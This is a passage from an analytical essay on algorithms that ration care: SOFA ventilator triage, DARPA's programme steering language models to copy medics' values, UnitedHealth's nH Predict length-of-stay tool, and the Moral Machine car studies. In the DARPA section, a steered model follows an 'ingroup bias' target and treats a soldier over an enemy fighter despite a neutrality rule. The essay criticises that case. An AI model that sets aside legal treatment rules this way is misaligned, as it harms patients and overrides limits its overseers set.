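White and Lo say that using all eight scores avoids arbitrary cut-points, while using the colour groups stops tiny differences on a largely untested scale from deciding who gets treatment. They consider both approaches reasonable. But the eight-point scale has its own cut-offs, at SOFA totals of 6, 9 and 12, and the colour groups produce more ties.

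Age is the first tie-breaker. Patients aged 12 to 40 come first, then those aged 41 to 60, those aged 61 to 75, and everyone older. White and Lo argue that younger people have had the least chance to live through life's stages. They also recommend priority for people vital to the emergency response, including cleaners as well as doctors. If a hospital uses the colour groups, it breaks any remaining ties by the original points and then by lottery.

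This order can work against the aim of saving the most lives. If two red patients have no other illness, a 40-year-old with a SOFA total of 11 gets the ventilator ahead of a 41-year-old with a total of 2, because age comes before the original points. Yet by the policy's own measure, the 41-year-old is much more likely to survive.

A triage officer, who is not the patient's own doctor, applies the rules. Families can appeal against an initial refusal, but only on the ground that the team miscalculated the score or misapplied a tie-breaker. Doctors can withdraw a ventilator from a patient who gets much worse while others are waiting. An independent committee of at least three people decides appeals against withdrawal by majority vote. Neither kind of appeal can challenge the rules themselves, but families still have more recourse than Sarah Meredith had when she wanted to contest her liver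 score.

### How well SOFA predicted death

SOFA is poorly suited to COVID-19 because it adds up scores from separate organ systems. *Development and Internal Validation of a New Prognostic Model* cites Raschke and colleagues, who emphasised that even critical COVID-19 is mostly severe failure of one organ system, the lungs. The lungs can add at most four points to the SOFA total, so a patient with no other organ damage falls in the best band, however likely they are to die.

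The same article describes a study of 15,112 patients at 86 US centres, in which SOFA scores from before patients went on a ventilator poorly predicted which patients would die, and age alone predicted this better. Adding age to SOFA improved the prediction, but the researchers still advised caution about using the score to ration ventilators.

*Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction*, a smaller study, found the opposite. It looked back at 320 patients with severe breathing trouble at Henry Ford Hospital and reported an accuracy of 0.883, where 0.5 is guessing. But only 111 of them went on a ventilator. A triage officer has to rank people who all need a ventilator, which is harder than separating moderately ill patients from dying ones, so the larger study is much better evidence about triage.

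Errors also differed by race. Miller, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, studied 95,549 intensive care patients and found that Black patients died less often than white patients with equivalent SOFA scores. The score therefore overestimated Black patients' risk of death, and crisis plans that used it would have given them lower priority than their actual chances of survival justified. According to *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems*, a study of 166,751 patients from before the pandemic found that SOFA and two other severity scores overpredicted deaths among Black and Hispanic patients.

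*Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* examined 2,320 patients at the five hospitals of the Yale New Haven health system. It found that Black patients were more likely than white patients to have a SOFA total of 6 or more, the first cut-off, but Hispanic patients were not. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes*, which studied another health system, found higher SOFA totals among Black patients but no significant difference in hospital deaths.

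Miller and colleagues found that Black patients did better than their scores predicted. This weakens the argument that unequal priority is acceptable if one group really is less likely to survive. Even someone who cares only about saving the most lives should want to correct the score.

### The disability complaints

In *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds*, White and Lo (2020) criticised older plans that barred whole groups from intensive care, such as people with severe heart failure or severe cognitive impairment. They thought people in those groups would take such rules to mean that their lives were "not worth saving". The rules were also unnecessary, because a hospital can keep everyone eligible and rank them. State guidance with such exclusions had led to a federal civil rights investigation, according to *UPMC develops 8-point system to allocate scarce ventilators*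 in Becker's Hospital Review.

Disability groups had complained to the US health department's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the laws against disability discrimination in health care. In April 2020 the office closed its case against Alabama after the state withdrew an old plan suggesting that people with severe intellectual disabilities might be poor candidates for ventilators. Pennsylvania had endorsed an approach like White and Lo's in March. It settled a complaint in April by removing criteria that automatically lowered the priority of people with particular disabilities and by requiring an individual assessment of each patient.

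Tennessee and Utah changed their plans that summer. They told hospitals not to reassign a ventilator that a disabled patient had brought from home. They also told doctors to adjust their scoring where an existing disability would distort it. Someone who never speaks, for instance, can score badly on SOFA's test of brain function without being any closer to death.

The Pittsburgh policy also changed. In March it added points for illnesses that might affect long-term survival. The April version (University of Pittsburgh, 2020) counted only a severely limited life expectancy and called for individual assessments based on objective medical knowledge. But NCHA's *North Carolina Protocol for Allocating Scarce Inpatient Critical Care Resources* (2020), dated 6 April, still had the broader wording.

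The narrower wording saves fewer life-years. White and Lo had argued that many people would favour a patient who stands to lose 40 years over one whose chronic illness will probably kill them within a few. Under the April version, the illness may no longer count against the second patient. This trade-off seems reasonable, because a list of diagnoses is a crude way to predict how long someone will live, and the predictions are likely to be least accurate for disabled people who are doing well.

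A year later, the University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) allowed rationing only after robust efforts to transfer patients to other hospitals had failed. This may have been the most useful change, since ranking patients is unnecessary if another hospital has a free ventilator.

### Whether hospitals used the plans

In a response to White and Lo's *A Framework for Rationing Ventilators and Critical Care Beds*, published under the same title, Walsh and Nolan describe "palpable concern" among intensive care doctors in New York that ventilators would run out, but they discuss rationing as something that might happen. In September 2021 Idaho activated crisis standards statewide, which allowed its hospitals to ration care. The activation alone does not show that any hospital refused a patient a ventilator because of a score.

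There is very little public evidence that any US hospital used SOFA bands to refuse or remove a ventilator. The research on race applied the score to the records of patients who had already been treated. It shows how the plans would have ranked people, but it can't be used to count deaths caused by them.

### Copying a trusted medic

White and Lo wrote one set of values for every patient and triage officer, whereas In the Moment, a programme of the US military's research agency DARPA, allows the values to vary with the person who delegates the decision. Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the goal as algorithms for battlefield triage that share the key decision-making attributes of trusted humans. At the programme's launch, DARPA (2022) asked for ways to identify these attributes and for a score of how closely an algorithm matches a person, which would predict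 that person's trust in the algorithm.

An attribute is anything other than competence that shapes an expert's hard decisions. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists values, the need for information and the handling of uncertainty as examples. It states that there is no canonical set, and in 2025 the agency was still looking for attributes that predict trust.

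The programme aims not only to advise medics but also to develop algorithms that "can assume human-off-the-loop decision-making responsibilities" (quoted in Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, 2025). DARPA planned to begin with small military units and then move on to mass-casualty events (*In the Moment teams begin work*, 2023). Kitware, one of the contractors, says in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that the second phase began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity.

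To measure an attribute, researchers give people a series of invented emergencies and ask them to choose between casualties. In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) focused on how far someone prioritises saving the most lives and how far they favour patients likely to function well afterwards. Because a person's answers vary, the team fitted a smooth probability curve to them instead of using an average, then measured how much it differed from the AI system's curve.

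### Steering a language model

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) presents 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios. Whoever wrote a scenario also labelled its answers as high or low on an attribute, and at least one other researcher checked the labels. Twenty-one scenarios tested utilitarianism, defined as prioritising the best total outcome, but only three tested attachment to protocol.

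The dataset's labels are open to dispute. In one scenario, a doctor and an inexperienced colleague have six casualties. They can treat everyone together, which gives all six a moderate chance of survival, or the doctor can treat three well and leave three with a low chance. The dataset labels the second plan as more risk-averse. Suppose "moderate" means 50%, "high" 90% and "low" 10%. Both plans then save three people on average, and the second makes the total more predictable. But it also leaves three particular patients with a 10% chance, and many people would call that the riskier plan.

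Hu and colleagues steered the models by describing the desired attribute in the prompt. Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta, matched the high and low targets about half the time each without this description, and 80% and 76% of the time with it. The figures rose to 83% and 86% when the team also sampled answers under the opposite instruction and counted each as a vote against that answer. Another small model, Falcon 7B, hardly responded to steering.

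Steering a model towards different values can make it apply opposite moral principles. When Llama was told to value continuity of care, its answer kept an armed robber in the ambulance instead of swapping him for the clerk he had shot, and described judging a patient's worthiness as inappropriate. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a system set to reward moral desert prioritised treating a person who had tried to stop a thief over treating the thief, on the grounds that the person had more "moral merit".

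*Large Language Model Regression for Fine-grained and Aligned Decision-Making in Medical Triage* (Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a later method in which the language model only scores each option from 0 to 100 on an attribute. Simple arithmetic then makes the final choice by picking the option closest to the target. This improved the average match by 31% over an unsteered model.

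In their own example, an army medic has two patients, a soldier from the medic's unit and an enemy fighter, and the rules of engagement require neutral treatment of American and non-American casualties. The unsteered model cites the rules and treats the enemy. The steered system has a target of 90 for "ingroup bias". As designed, it compares each option's score with that target and does not factor in the neutrality rule. Treating the soldier scores 100 and treating the enemy scores 0, so it treats the soldier, the closer match.

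When there are several attributes, the system picks the option whose scores are closest to the target. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) does this by treating the scores as coordinates, but it tests the method on everyday moral questions and chatbot answers, not on triage. Suppose a medic's target is 0.9 for saving the most lives and 0.1 for favouring their own unit. Option A scores 0.6 and 0.1, and option B scores 0.9 and 0.5. A is 0.3 away from the target and B is 0.4 away, so the system picks A. If the designers count a gap in lives saved twice as heavily, A's distance becomes 0.6 and the system picks B. Someone still has to choose those weights, as with a ventilator formula.

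### What the trials found

Cohn and colleagues first tested 32 people, including military medics, emergency physicians and nurses, and found that a closer match didn't lead to more trust for either attribute. The team blamed unclear scenarios and too few questions, about 12 per attribute, when its early analysis had suggested 30 to 50. For the next study, it added estimates of injury severity and cut each scenario to six questions. In that study, a closer match predicted trust and willingness to delegate for the attribute of saving the most lives, but not reliably for quality of life.

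The researchers then developed a new way to score the attributes and applied it to the same study. With the new scores, both attributes predicted trust. The new method may well be better, but the researchers devised it after seeing which attribute had failed to predict trust, so this result needs confirming on new participants.

The programme's evaluation team has stronger results with other attributes. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports on 64 military medical staff and four attributes, including a patient's responsibility for the situation and closeness to the decision-maker's own unit. Participants trusted systems more when the systems' choices resembled their own, but the correlation was only about 0.22, so the match accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Participants who had to choose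 between a matched system and an unsteered one picked the matched one 85% of the time. A small but consistent preference can produce a figure that high, and the figure doesn't show whether participants would hand over a real patient or prefer the system to another medic.

Smith and colleagues gave simulated triage cases to 263 civilians with no medical training. Making the same choice as the AI nearly doubled the odds that a participant would give a higher trust rating. Explanations had their greatest effect on participants whose choice had matched the AI's, which suggests that explanations reinforce trust more than they create it.

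### Trust and being right

When a question has a correct answer, researchers can check whether people trust right answers and distrust wrong ones. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) did this for physicians using a system built on GPT-o3, and reported a 23.9% rate of trusting a wrong answer. A simpler version of the system led to more misplaced trust and distrust overall. DARPA's In the Moment programme can't run this check because it deliberately chooses questions on which experts disagree.

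Suppose one medic treats the worst injured first, and another tries to save the most people. Each will tend to trust a system that copies them and distrust one that copies the other. Their trust ratings therefore can't settle who should get the last unit of blood. The ratings also come from the medics who delegate, and the wounded might trust a different decision-maker.

The best defence of the programme is that these questions may have no single right answer. The medic would have decided by their own values anyway, so if the medic is dead or overwhelmed, a model that follows their known priorities could be better than an unsteered one, whose tendencies nobody chose. This argument is persuasive for the choice between saving the most lives and treating the sickest first, where thoughtful people disagree.

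But disagreement among experts doesn't make every answer acceptable. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated, whichever side they fought on. A system that accurately copied a medic who favours their own unit would break the law, even if that medic were typical. Cohn and colleagues warn that a strong preference for quality of life could push severely disabled patients down the order, which is close to what the civil rights complaints were about. They want personal profiles to supplement medical doctrine, not override it, which would mean setting some limits before applying anyone's profile. The example of the enemy fighter had no such limit.

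*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that rational delegation must consider how accurate an agent's beliefs are and which actions it can take, as well as whether its values match. For example, a system could share a medic's priorities exactly and still misjudge who is bleeding to death.

It is also unclear who would be accountable for such a death. The medic who supplied the profile answered questions about imaginary patients, perhaps months earlier. The contractor built a system to reproduce those answers, and a commander sent it into the field. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that personalised systems raise questions of accountability, but their trust scores don't identify who is accountable. Under White and Lo's policy, at least, a triage officer makes the decision and must be ready to explain the calculation to the family.

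## An insurer's prediction of when care should end

Many older Americans leave the hospital too weak to go home and spend a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing and physical therapy. They are already receiving care, unlike patients waiting for a liver or a ventilator, and their insurer decides how long to keep paying for it.

More than half of the people eligible for Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over, get it through a private Medicare Advantage plan. The government pays the insurer a set amount per member, so the insurer gains when a member's care costs less. In 2022, traditional Medicare paid an average of about $14,650 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for thirty days of nursing visits at home, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

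A company called naviHealth manages these stays for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers. UnitedHealthcare's parent, UnitedHealth Group, bought naviHealth in May 2020. Staff at naviHealth use a tool called nH Predict to estimate, among other things, when a patient will leave.

### What nH Predict estimates

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), filed with sworn statements from its managers, states that nH Predict estimates each patient's length of stay, likely physical improvement, amount of therapy, risk of returning to hospital and need for help after discharge. The tool's data come only from past stays in skilled nursing facilities. According to a lawsuit summarised in ThinkAdvisor's *UnitedHealth Faces Suit Over AI-Based Medicare Advantage Claim Denials* (2023), the tool compares the patient's diagnosis,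 age, living situation and physical function with six million patient records.

The estimated length of stay therefore reflects how long similar patients stayed, which may differ from how long this patient needs to stay. Medicare covers a patient who needs daily skilled care that, in practice, only such a facility can provide. Someone can meet that test on day 30 even if most similar patients went home on day 20.

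How long past patients stayed also depended on money. Traditional Medicare charges patients part of the cost after day 20 and stops paying after day 100, so some people may leave before they are ready. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and researcher of algorithmic bias, told the health news site STAT in remarks that Futurism reprinted. He said people leave because they can't pay or have poor insurance, and that the algorithm learns those inequalities. It would reproduce them even if it predicted stays perfectly.

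### How an estimate could lead to a refusal

In UnitedHealth's account, about 1,500 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, follow patients through their stays. They use nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help choose the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies. A coordinator can extend coverage, but only a medical director, who is a doctor, can end it. Doubtful cases go to one of about 122 medical directors. The company swears that the directors apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict.

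Even on this account, the estimate influences when someone questions a stay. That alone should do little harm, because a review of a patient who clearly needs more care should end in an extension. Whether it does depends largely on how free the coordinators and doctors are to disagree with the estimate.

In at least one case, a doctor did cite the estimate in an assessment. The Senate subcommittee obtained an nH Predict report that projected 16.6 days for a patient admitted in June 2019. The patient's lawyer said naviHealth refused further coverage on day 17. Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters who investigated the tool, describe a patient named Walter with the same 16.6-day estimate. Records they obtained show that a naviHealth medical director cited that figure two days before the refusal, while asserting that Walter had recovered enough to no longer qualify.

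The case casts some doubt on the claim that doctors decide without the tool, although citing a number doesn't prove that it determined the decision. Walter also had a different insurer, and UnitedHealth did not yet own naviHealth.

### Within 1% of the prediction

STAT reported that naviHealth turned the estimate into a performance target. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, documents STAT obtained show that managers told staff in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the projected days, and narrowed the margin to 1% in 2023. *Denied by AI*, STAT's summary of its series for the Online Journalism Awards, adds that employees who did not comply risked losing their jobs. *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024) reports that when employees argued that a patient needed longer, the company's doctors deferred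 to the algorithm. These are journalists' findings from documents and interviews, and no court has ruled on them.

Suppose nH Predict estimates 20 days. The tolerance looks like this for one patient, and for a group of 25 patients who all have the same estimate:

| Target | Room on one 20-day stay | Room across 25 such stays |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3% | 14.4 hours | 15 days |
| Within 1% | 4.8 hours | 5 days |

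If the target applied to each patient, it would leave no room for clinical judgement, because insurers pay by the day and 20 days is the only whole number within either limit. STAT calls it an "overall target", which may mean an average. If so, a coordinator could keep one patient longer, but under the 1% target one extra week would exceed the whole group's allowance, so someone else would have to leave early, much as under a quota.

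Even if the estimates are right on average, a coordinator could regularly hit an average target only by adjusting stays to fit it, because long and short stays cancel out only over a large number of patients. If individual stays have a standard deviation of eight days (an invented but plausible figure), the average of 25 stays has a standard deviation of 1.6 days. A coordinator who followed clinical need would then land within 1% of the target only about one time in ten.

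### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, if a central bank restricts one kind of money because its growth tracks inflation, people can switch to other kinds, and the link weakens.

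A length-of-stay target has a slightly different effect. Imagine a patient who needs 27 days of care but whom the tool predicts will need 20. Without the target, she stays 27 days and the records show a seven-day error. If staff discharge her on day 20 to meet the target, the records show no error. The tool appears to have improved, but only the staff's behaviour has changed, and the length of her stay now reveals less about her recovery. If developers later refitted the tool to those records, it would predict 20 days for patients like her.

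A fair test needs an outcome that staff do not adjust to match the estimate, such as whether patients return to hospital or can dress themselves a month later. Better still, naviHealth could hide the estimate from staff for a random sample of patients and see how long those patients stay.

Such a test might favour shorter stays. The Senate report cites studies, including one on hip fractures, in which Medicare Advantage patients used less rehabilitation than people in traditional Medicare and did as well or better. These studies, which mostly used data from 2018 or earlier, are a good reason not to treat every early discharge as a harm, but they don't show that a particular patient was ready to leave on the predicted day.

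### What the Senate figures show

In October 2024 the subcommittee's majority staff published the rates at which the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused prior authorisation, the approval an insurer gives before care begins. These rates cover requests to enter a facility, whereas the targets STAT reported concerned when stays ended.

| Share of skilled nursing requests refused | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
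|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 1.4% | 4.1% | 7.3% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 7.1% | 4.5% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 18.8% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate rose ninefold, and the number of refusals rose from about 3,000 to 34,000. Across all facilities that patients enter after hospital, its refusal rate rose from 8.7% to 22.7%, while its rate for all care barely changed. The report stresses that 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed this care for the insurer.

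The same data give reasons to doubt that nH Predict caused the rise in refusals. Humana had been a naviHealth client since 2017, yet its refusal rate was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2019. UnitedHealthcare's refusals also rose from 43.6% to 71.4% at inpatient rehabilitation facilities, where the company has sworn that it does not use the tool. Something broader seems to have changed at UnitedHealthcare. In early 2021, for instance, it tested a different program, which sped up reviews and increased refusals. According to the minutes of a company meeting, the increase came from evidence earlier reviewers had missed.

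nH Predict did have some part in admissions. A January 2022 presentation described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement after hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the document was wrong if it implied that the algorithm made these decisions. Yet UnitedHealth Group acknowledges that, from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for a skilled nursing stay to a doctor. It says the doctors never relied on the tool to refuse one.

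### Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth

The families of two dead patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their *Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company used the 1% target to limit employees' discretion to depart from the prediction. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) also alleges that UnitedHealth used AI in place of medical professionals and knew the AI had a 90% error rate.

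That figure comes from the allegation that more than 90% of the nH Predict refusals that patients appealed were reversed. A parallel *Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Humana, which also uses the tool, alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and about 18 reversals, and nobody would have checked the other 9,980 refusals. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, although some with equally strong cases are too ill to try.

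The health department's Inspector General offers a better guide to the error rate. Staff there examined a sample of requests refused in 2019 and found that 13% of them met Medicare's rules, according to the Senate report. That is far below 90%, but still serious. The sample covered prior authorisation by Medicare Advantage insurers in general, so it doesn't measure nH Predict's error rate either.

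Lokken entered hospital in May 2022 with a fractured leg and ankle. UnitedHealth admits that it stopped covering his care and that he appealed. According to ThinkAdvisor's account of the suit, the company stopped paying for Tetzloff's care after 20 days in a nursing facility. He and his wife appealed and lost, and he paid about $7,000 a month himself for ten months. McKnight's reports that both families paid for care until the men died in 2023. The timing does not show that the refusals caused their deaths. By September 2026, estates represented five of the eight patients then named in the case.

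UnitedHealth denies nearly all of this. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan, and that the suit "has no merit". UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, repeats the denials and argues that the patients' circumstances differ too much for a class action.

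In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived. They depend on whether UnitedHealthcare kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, which is a much narrower question than whether patients got the care they needed. UnitedHealthcare might have kept that promise even if doctors signed whatever the tool suggested, and it certainly would have if they made honest mistakes.

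The *Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, dated 9 March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the purpose of the nH Predict tool and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records on how it evaluated and disciplined the relevant staff. But the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, did not require it to reveal the tool's source code, data or rules, and she deferred the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions.

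In the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September, Elkins moved the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence on class certification to 14 October. Certification would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of other patients. As of early September, the court had not certified a class or found that nH Predict denied anyone care.

### When researchers could see inside

Outsiders have studied another kind of health software more closely, one that selects patients for extra care. Obermeyer and three colleagues published their study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, in *Science* in 2019. They did not name the product, but journalists identified it as ImpactPro, which scores patients by cost and comes from Optum, also part of UnitedHealth Group.

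The researchers had the algorithm's scores, its inputs and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. Patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically considered for the programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

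The researchers then trained new models on the same data to predict different things. Black patients made up 14.1% of those with the top 3% of risk scores when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The software's maker tested the original software on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. Working with the researchers, it combined predictions of health and cost, which reduced the gap in illness between Black and white patients with the same score by 84%.

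This result is encouraging because changing the target variable removed most of the measured bias without new patient data. A similar repair might have nH Predict estimate the chance that a patient could manage safely at home instead of the expected length of stay. That would not be enough if managers still punished staff for disagreeing with the estimate. Obermeyer's team could find the problem because they had the scores and an independent measure of illness. The Minnesota order does not give the plaintiffs that kind of access to nH Predict's data and rules.

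### Medicare's new rules and its own pilot

Stricter rules from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, took effect in January 2024. A Medicare Advantage insurer may now refuse care in a particular kind of facility only if the patient doesn't meet traditional Medicare's criteria for it. Insurers may add criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete. In a February 2024 memo, CMS said that insurers may use software to help predict a length of stay, but must base their decisions on the individual patient's circumstances.

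The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations objected that CMS had not explained how insurers should keep the prediction from influencing that decision. The criticism is fair because a reviewer who has seen "20 days" cannot easily forget it. The subcommittee's staff recommended that CMS collect refusal rates for each type of care, audit insurers whose rates jump, and require insurers' internal committees to write rules against undue influence from software. In August 2024, CMS proposed collecting more detailed data. A ban on staff targets tied to predictions would address STAT's findings more directly.

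CMS has brought AI-assisted prior authorisation into traditional Medicare, which had rarely required approval in advance. In June 2025 it announced the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model, or WISeR, a six-year pilot starting in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments that CMS considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and some knee surgery. The pilot does not cover nursing facility stays or emergency care. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. If a doctor doesn't ask for approval in advance, the claim faces a review before Medicare pays.

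The case for WISeR is that useless treatment wastes public money and can injure patients. But CMS pays the reviewing companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for the quality of their work. In the Lokken case, by contrast, UnitedHealth agreed to produce documents showing that its medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they refused. Averted spending is a proxy for averted waste, so Goodhart's law applies here too. Refusing a necessary operation saves as much as refusing a useless one, so the quality adjustment has to distinguish between them. Independent doctors could check a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody appealed, to find out how much of the averted spending would have been wasted.

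## Self-driving cars and rules for unavoidable crashes

A self-driving car distributes risk every time it chooses a speed or a position in its lane. Most public debate has been about a much rarer situation, in which the car is about to crash and can only choose whom to hit. In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology turned this situation into an online game, the Moral Machine, to find out what people would want the car to do.

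### What the Moral Machine asked

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions made by players of a game in 233 countries and territories. Each question in the game shows a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group of characters if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the player clicks on the outcome they prefer.

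The groups had one to five characters of twenty types, including babies, doctors, homeless people and dogs. The scenarios varied nine factors: species, number, age, gender, fitness, social status, whether pedestrians were crossing legally, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas. Each player saw 13 at a time. One was completely random, and the others tested the first six factors twice each while varying the last three at random.

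Because of this random variation, the researchers could estimate the effect of each factor separately. They calculated how much more often players spared characters with one attribute than with its opposite, averaged over everything else in the scene. For age the difference was 0.49, meaning players spared the younger group about three times in four. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players had weaker preferences for sparing women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

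Awad and colleagues then grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster included North America and much of Europe, the Eastern one included countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one included Latin America and some countries under French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Players from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for sparing more people, and players from countries with large gaps between rich and poor were more inclined to spare people of high status.

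*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) reproduces scores for four countries from the experiment's website:

| Preference for sparing | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Younger people | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| People of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The website sets the weakest preference among 117 countries to 0 and the strongest to 1, so Japan's 0.00 means that its players had the weakest preference for saving more people, not necessarily that they had no preference.

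The players were volunteers, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want.

### Turning votes into a rule

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Noothigattu and colleagues, proposes a way for cars to act on such votes. Nobody has voted on the exact scene in front of a particular car, so the system predicts how people would vote on it. It has four steps:

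1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
2. Fit a model to each voter, with a weight for every feature of an outcome, such as the number of children killed.
3. Average the voters' weights to get one model of the whole public.
4. In a real dilemma, use that model to predict how the public would rank the options, and apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings.

A theorem lets the car choose quickly during a crash by calculating one score per option instead of simulating an election. Option A "swap-dominates" option B if every ranking that places A above B is at least as popular as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. In the models the paper uses, the option with the highest average score swap-dominates the rest, and most natural voting rules would choose it.

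However, the averaging can produce a choice that most voters oppose. Suppose three voters each give one point to every life saved, and one of them gives a child 4.5 extra points. The average is one point per life and 1.5 extra per child. A car using these averages would save one child (2.5 points) over two adults (2 points), although two of the three voters would save the adults.

*Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the method to a standard under which one option beats another if a majority prefers it. For natural models of the public, both standards favour the same option. This is reassuring about the fourth step, but the majority is the averaged model's prediction and may differ from the majority of actual voters. The article does not resolve how to stop people from manipulating the result. In the example above, the third voter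 could gain influence by answering as if children mattered even more.

*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises the more basic objection that an action isn't right just because people prefer it. If the players in a region are prejudiced, cars programmed to follow their preferences will reproduce that prejudice. One can reply that elections also turn preferences into binding rules, and that a public vote gives a rule some legitimacy. But democracies usually limit what a majority may do to everyone else, and it seems reasonable to apply such a limit to a vote on whose life counts for less.

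### When equal treatment is an option

Players of the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore age or gender. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in the US and UK which of two groups a self-driving car should be programmed to save, and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Among people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it.

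In another study by Bigman and Gray, 89.9% of participants preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considers age, gender and status. The researchers point out that a forced choice between Black and white victims might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would take this as evidence that the public wants racist cars.

The Moral Machine team replied that the wording had helped the equal option, because only the other two options mentioned killing. They wrote that it would have been just as accurate to offer a car that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions, though 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

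The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who had set sliders to show how much each factor should matter, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Equality was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, but players still favoured the young. The sliders started at positions estimated from each player's earlier choices, which may have pulled the answers towards those choices. Even so, the two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests, and differ mainly about children. Few people who think about it want cars to consider status or gender, and players preferred to save more people under both methods.

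Paulo and Bigman later argued that "equal" treatment is ambiguous, and suggested asking about impartiality instead. The term could describe a car that ignores age and saves the larger group, or one that tosses a coin between one person and five, as John Taurek would.

### The German rules

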